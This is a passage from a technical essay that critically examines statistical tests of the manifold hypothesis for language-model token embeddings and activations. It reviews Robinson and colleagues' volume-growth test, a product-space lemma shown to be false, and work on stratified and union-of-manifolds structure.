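Steering can work along a curve even if natural activations don't fill it. Gupta and colleagues found almost no activations between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, yet steering the same model from Monday to Tuesday passes through that gap without trouble. A network with continuous layers has to give some intermediate output there, even if no text ever produces activations in the gap.

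One could test this by fitting the curve without the lists whose mean is 350, then checking whether their activations lie on the curve or on the straight line between the averages for 300 and 400. Sarfati and colleagues did something similar with probes and found that they could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. Checking the activations themselves would give better evidence of whether the curve is real.

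## Statistical tests of the smooth-manifold assumption

Steering along a curve can succeed even where there are no natural activations, so it cannot establish that a concept set is a manifold. A statistical test assumes that the data come from a specified kind of manifold and measures how surprising the sample would be under that assumption. A very surprising sample is a reason to reject the assumption, but an unsurprising one is only weak evidence for it, because many sets that are not manifolds could also have produced that sample.

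### A test with unknown constants

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, considers all manifolds without boundary that have a given intrinsic dimension d, volume at most V and reach at least τ. Their algorithm uses a random sample to choose between two statements:

- Some manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has an average squared distance of at most Cε from the data.
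- No manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has an average squared distance of at most ε/C from the data.

As in Lerario and colleagues' theorem about algebraic sets, both answers can be true at once. The constant C depends only on d, but the paper does not give its value. If C is 2, a positive answer for a reach of 1 guarantees a manifold with a reach of at least 0.5. If C is 1,000, the guaranteed reach is only 0.001, which allows very sharp bends.

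A 2018 theorem on reconstructing a manifold from noisy samples has the same problem. According to *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026), the reconstruction works at a scale between √(στ)·D^(1/4) and τ/(C·d^C), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of D coordinates. Such a scale exists only if σ is at most τ/(C²·d^(2C)·√D). For a surface (d = 2) in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is τ/256 if C = 1 and about τ/6,700,000,000 if C = 10, so without knowing C, nobody can tell whether the theorem covers a given dataset.

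### Counting tokens in a growing ball

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, built a test that one can actually run. It relies on the fact that the number of evenly spread points within a small distance r of a given point grows like r on a curve, r² on a surface and rᵈ on a d-dimensional manifold. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is therefore a straight line with slope d. Here are three invented examples:

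| Radius | Count, example A | Count, example B | Count, example C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 320 |
| 8 | 640 | 160 | 2,560 |

From radius 1 to 2, the count rises fourfold in every example, so the slope is log 4/log 2 = 2. Beyond radius 2, the slope stays at 2 in example A, as it would on a surface. It falls to 1 in example B, because the count only doubles each time the radius doubles, and rises to 3 in example C.

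For each token in a model's vocabulary, the test has four steps:

1. Measure the distance from its embedding to every other token's embedding.
2. Count the tokens within radius r for increasing r, and plot the counts on logarithmic axes.
3. Estimate the slopes, using only radii below an estimate of the reach.
4. Reject the manifold hypothesis at that token if the slope changes and the p-value is below 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of so large a change if the hypothesis were true.)

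Example B would fail this test, but a long, narrow strip of paper could produce it. A small disk of radius r on the strip has an area proportional to r², but once the disk is wider than the strip, the area of the strip inside it grows only in proportion to r. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a weaker assumption, the fiber-bundle hypothesis. It allows a smooth set, possibly with an edge, that extends a long way in some directions (the base) and a short way in others (the fibers). The base might be signal and the fibers noise. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as the radius grows but can never rise, so only example C violates it.

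In GPT-2, the curve for the token "#" has a slope of about 53 that does not change significantly. At that slope, increasing the radius from 3.6 to 4.0 multiplies the number of neighbours in the ball by about 270. Nearly all of these neighbours are therefore about equally far from the token, and the test gives little information about the space immediately around it.

### How many rejections chance would produce

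A preprint version of the paper gives these results for four models. The third column, added here, is 0.1% of the vocabulary size, the number of false rejections expected if the manifold hypothesis were true and every token were tested at the 0.001 significance level.

| Model | Tokens | Expected by chance | Manifold rejections | Fiber-bundle rejections, smaller radii | Fiber-bundle rejections, larger radii |
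|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 50 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 32 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 32 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 50 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The four models together have 195 manifold rejections, and chance would give about 165. The tests aren't independent, because nearby tokens share many of their neighbours. If they were independent, a total of 195 or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

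According to the table's caption, the smallest p-values are corrected for multiple testing, by an unnamed method. If the researchers had corrected every p-value before applying the cut-off, hardly any of the 195 rejections would be due to chance. But then there would be no reason for the number of rejections to be so close to 0.1% of the vocabulary in all four models, so the cut-off probably applies to uncorrected p-values.

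On that reading, the usual Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tokens in the model. Seven rejections stay below 0.05: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia. Every model has at least one, and one genuine violation is enough to rule out the assumed kind of manifold. The evidence against that assumption therefore holds if such tiny p-values are accurate, but most of the tokens listed as irregular are no longer significant after the correction.

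The evidence against the fiber-bundle hypothesis is weaker. Llemma's only rejection has a p-value of about 0.0003, and chance could produce about ten values that small among 32,016 tokens. After the correction, the only remaining rejection is for "Xan" in GPT-2. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) reports rejections of the fiber-bundle hypothesis at p < 3 × 10⁻⁷ for three of the four models, but for Llemma and Mistral, p-values that small come from the manifold test.

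Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregular tokens often have several meanings. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But many ordinary words are ambiguous, and the paper doesn't test whether ambiguity is more common among irregular tokens than in the whole vocabulary. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, yet no identifiable word or fragment appears on both lists of rejections. Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences to training. If the rejections reflected ambiguity, the two lists would probably overlap somewhat, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap.

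### Other reasons for a slope to change

The slope equals the dimension only if the points are spread fairly evenly inside the ball. Suppose we draw 50,000 points from a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and count the points inside balls around its centre. A ball of radius 7.5 contains about 6 points, and a ball of radius 9 contains about 4,100. The slope is about 46 at radius 7.5 and 24 at radius 9, although the space is flat and has 100 dimensions everywhere. The slope falls only because the cloud becomes less dense away from its centre.

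Of the 195 manifold rejections, only 23 involve a significant rise in slope. The slope falls when points thin out away from a token, so uneven density could explain much of this imbalance. The slope can rise when a token sits in a sparse region surrounded by denser ones.

Sharp bending can also change the slope. For example, suppose a hairpin curve has two long, straight arms that are 1 apart. A ball centered on one arm, far from the bend, contains only part of that arm when its radius is below 1, and the slope is 1. Larger balls also contain part of the other arm. Between radius 1 and 2, the length of curve inside the ball grows by a factor of 3.7, which gives a slope of 1.9. The curve is smooth everywhere, but its reach is at most 0.5.

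The test is meant to avoid this by using only radii below the reach, but Robinson and colleagues had to estimate the reach by inspecting the same kind of curves for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a rejection may mean high curvature rather than a singularity. Some smooth manifold passes through any finite set of points, so a rejection can at most rule out a gently curved manifold sampled evenly enough for the counts to follow its dimension.

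They also identify possible cusps at "ember" and "P" in a picture of Mistral's embeddings, and pinch points, like the narrow places in a chain of sausages, at ":" and "ly". But the picture reduces 4,096 dimensions to three, which can create such features. For example, the curve (t², t³, t) from an earlier section is smooth, but it has a cusp if the third coordinate is dropped.

### Dimensions that differ between tokens

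The paper also argues from differences between tokens, which does not depend on changes of slope at single tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the estimated dimension varies widely across each vocabulary. At the smaller radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have estimates of 20 or less and a quarter have 531 or more. For Mistral, the figures are 9 and 220. A poster by Robinson and colleagues shows several peaks in the distribution of estimates and labels three groups of tokens, one of numbers and calendar words, one of single English words, and one of mostly word fragments.

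This is better evidence against a single manifold than the rejections are, because it involves most of the vocabulary and the groups make sense. But some of the estimates are hard to believe. For Llemma, all three quartiles are 4,096, the number of coordinates. With a slope of 4,096, increasing the radius by 0.1% would multiply the count by 60, so the figure is probably a cap on the estimate rather than a measurement.

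Density affects these estimates too. Rare fragments may also stay close to their random starting values during training, and random vectors look high-dimensional.

### Whether longer contexts help

A preprint version of the paper argues that surrounding text cannot reliably remove irregularities in the space of token embeddings, even though a model never uses an embedding in isolation. If T is the space of token embeddings, then sequences of w tokens form the product space Tʷ. The argument uses a lemma which states that if X and X × Y are manifolds, then Y must be one too. If T is not a manifold, it would follow that whenever Tʷ is a manifold, Tʷ⁺¹ is not.

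The lemma is false. In the 1950s R. H. Bing constructed the dogbone space by shrinking each arc in a certain family in ordinary three-dimensional space to a point. The result is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma's proof treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a smooth map between manifolds, which assumes the conclusion.

The conclusion still holds for irregularities where the dimension changes, because dimensions add in a product. If T has dimension 2 near token a and 3 near token b, then T² has dimension 4 near (a, a), 5 near (a, b) and 6 near (b, b). If these regions belong to one connected set, that set cannot be a manifold, and the same is true for sequences of any length.

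The poster still states that longer contexts and fine-tuning do not resolve the instabilities, but it cites a different theorem. The theorem concerns a T that lies in some manifold of dimension d, a model whose activations have ℓ numbers, and m tokens of output collected from a context of w tokens. If m is greater than 2wd/ℓ and at most w, a generic transformer maps Tʷ into its outputs without merging any points, so every singularity survives. For Mistral, with d = 48 and both w and ℓ equal to 4,096, this requires 97 output tokens. For GPT-2, with d = 389, it requires 1,038, which is more than the model's context of 1,024.

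These values of d are medians over the vocabulary, but the containing manifold has to hold every token, so its dimension must be at least the highest local dimension. Even the upper quartile of d raises the requirement for Mistral to 441 tokens, which is still possible. In GPT-2 the upper quartile is 531, more than half of 768, so no number of output tokens within the context is enough. The result also holds only generically, so training can produce an exception.

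Even where the theorem applies, a surviving singularity need not make a model unstable. When one embedding moves slightly, the change in the model's output depends on how steep the function it computes is at that point, not on how other tokens are arranged nearby. For example, the function x + y is as stable where two lines cross as it is anywhere else in the plane. The paper predicts that prompts with irregular tokens get less stable responses, but it leaves the experiments to future work.

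We also can't learn much about concept sets from this test, because the token embedding table has only a few entries for a word such as "Tuesday". The method works on any collection of points, so researchers could apply it to activations instead. They could then collect as many activations as they needed to make the balls small, which is impossible with a fixed vocabulary.

### Separate manifolds for separate classes

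A weaker assumption is that the data lie on several manifolds. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), by Brown and colleagues, assumes that images come from connected manifolds that do not touch and may differ in dimension. This is weaker than assuming a single manifold only because the dimensions may differ, since separate manifolds of the same dimension together count as one disconnected manifold.

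Brown and colleagues first checked whether common image datasets fall into separate pieces, then estimated the dimension of each piece. According to Schulte and Rügamer, images from the same class seemed to lie in one connected region, different classes seemed to lie in separate regions, and the estimated dimension varied between classes.

Separate manifolds are plausible for handwritten digits, because there need not be a gradual series of genuine digits between a 3 and a 7. The evidence that the manifolds differ in dimension is weaker, since the estimates also depend on how densely each class is sampled. These results concern the images. Even if the images form a union of disjoint manifolds, a network's activations need not, because the network can map two separate manifolds onto sets that intersect.

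### Strata in language models

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for pieces of different dimension in the last hidden layer of language models. They took 500 texts from each of six collections, including film reviews, tweets and news articles. They trained seven small models, called experts, to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. The experts could use between 8 and 32 directions, and another small network set the weight given to each expert. The procedure sorted the activations into five groups, which they call strata.

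Li and Sarwate measured each group's dimension by the number of principal components needed to capture 75% of its variance. For Llama-3.2-1B, the five groups needed 2, 16, 4, 16 and 13 components. Texts from similar collections tended to fall in the same group. They conclude that the activations lie on several local smooth manifolds of different dimensions rather than on a single one.

The experiment does not establish this, because the number of groups was set to five in advance and the method returns five groups for any data. Cutting a single smooth, curved sheet into five pieces would usually also produce pieces that need different numbers of principal components. The experiment does not include a comparison with data from a known manifold.

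The experiment's two measures of complexity also give conflicting results. In Llama, the group that needed 2 components used experts with 18.4 directions on average, while the group that needed 13 used experts with 17.1. In RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, the averages were all between 19.5 and 20.7. Using all seven experts equally would give 20, so the choice of expert provides little information about dimension there. The experiment also doesn't test whether the groups meet, which would distinguish a stratified space from separate clusters.

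*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) studies how volume grows with radius in a game-playing setting. *A Type Theory of Sense* builds a formal theory of meaning for stratified spaces and cites the token-embedding results as motivation. But Robinson and colleagues state that their tests give no evidence for any particular alternative to a smooth manifold, so rejecting a smooth manifold does not show that the space is stratified.

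### What still works without one smooth manifold

Many methods need only part of the smooth assumption. They often still work if the data lie on several manifolds, although some fail where the pieces meet:

| Use of the assumption | Separate manifolds | Pieces that meet |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a flat space to close neighbours | Works within each piece | Fails near the meeting points |
| Estimating intrinsic dimension | One value per piece | One value per piece, unreliable near the meeting points |
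| Measuring distance along the set | Only within a piece | Possible along connected paths, which may have corners |
| Steering along a fitted curve | Works within a piece | Works until the curve branches |
| Recovering holes from samples | Needs dense samples of every piece | The guarantees based on reach fail at crossings |
| Describing the set by polynomials | Works if each piece is algebraic | Works if each piece is algebraic |

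Multiplying the equations of several pieces gives one polynomial equation that describes them all. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 and the line y = 3 together satisfy (x² + y² − 1)(y − 3) = 0, which has degree 3. However, the degree can grow with every piece.

*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) presents a method for choosing which problems to give a language model during reinforcement learning. The method assumes only local structure. It uses the model's activations to group the problems into clusters, which it repeatedly splits into smaller ones. It stops splitting a cluster that passes a "chart test", which requires a low estimated dimension and a connected network of near neighbours. It also stops when no further clusters appear or they become too small.

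The chart test does not check smoothness. Two crossing lines would pass, since they are connected and have dimension 1 almost everywhere. This matters little here, because the method only requires that problems with similar activations tend to be useful at similar stages of training. Following a tangent direction through the crossing would require a stricter test.
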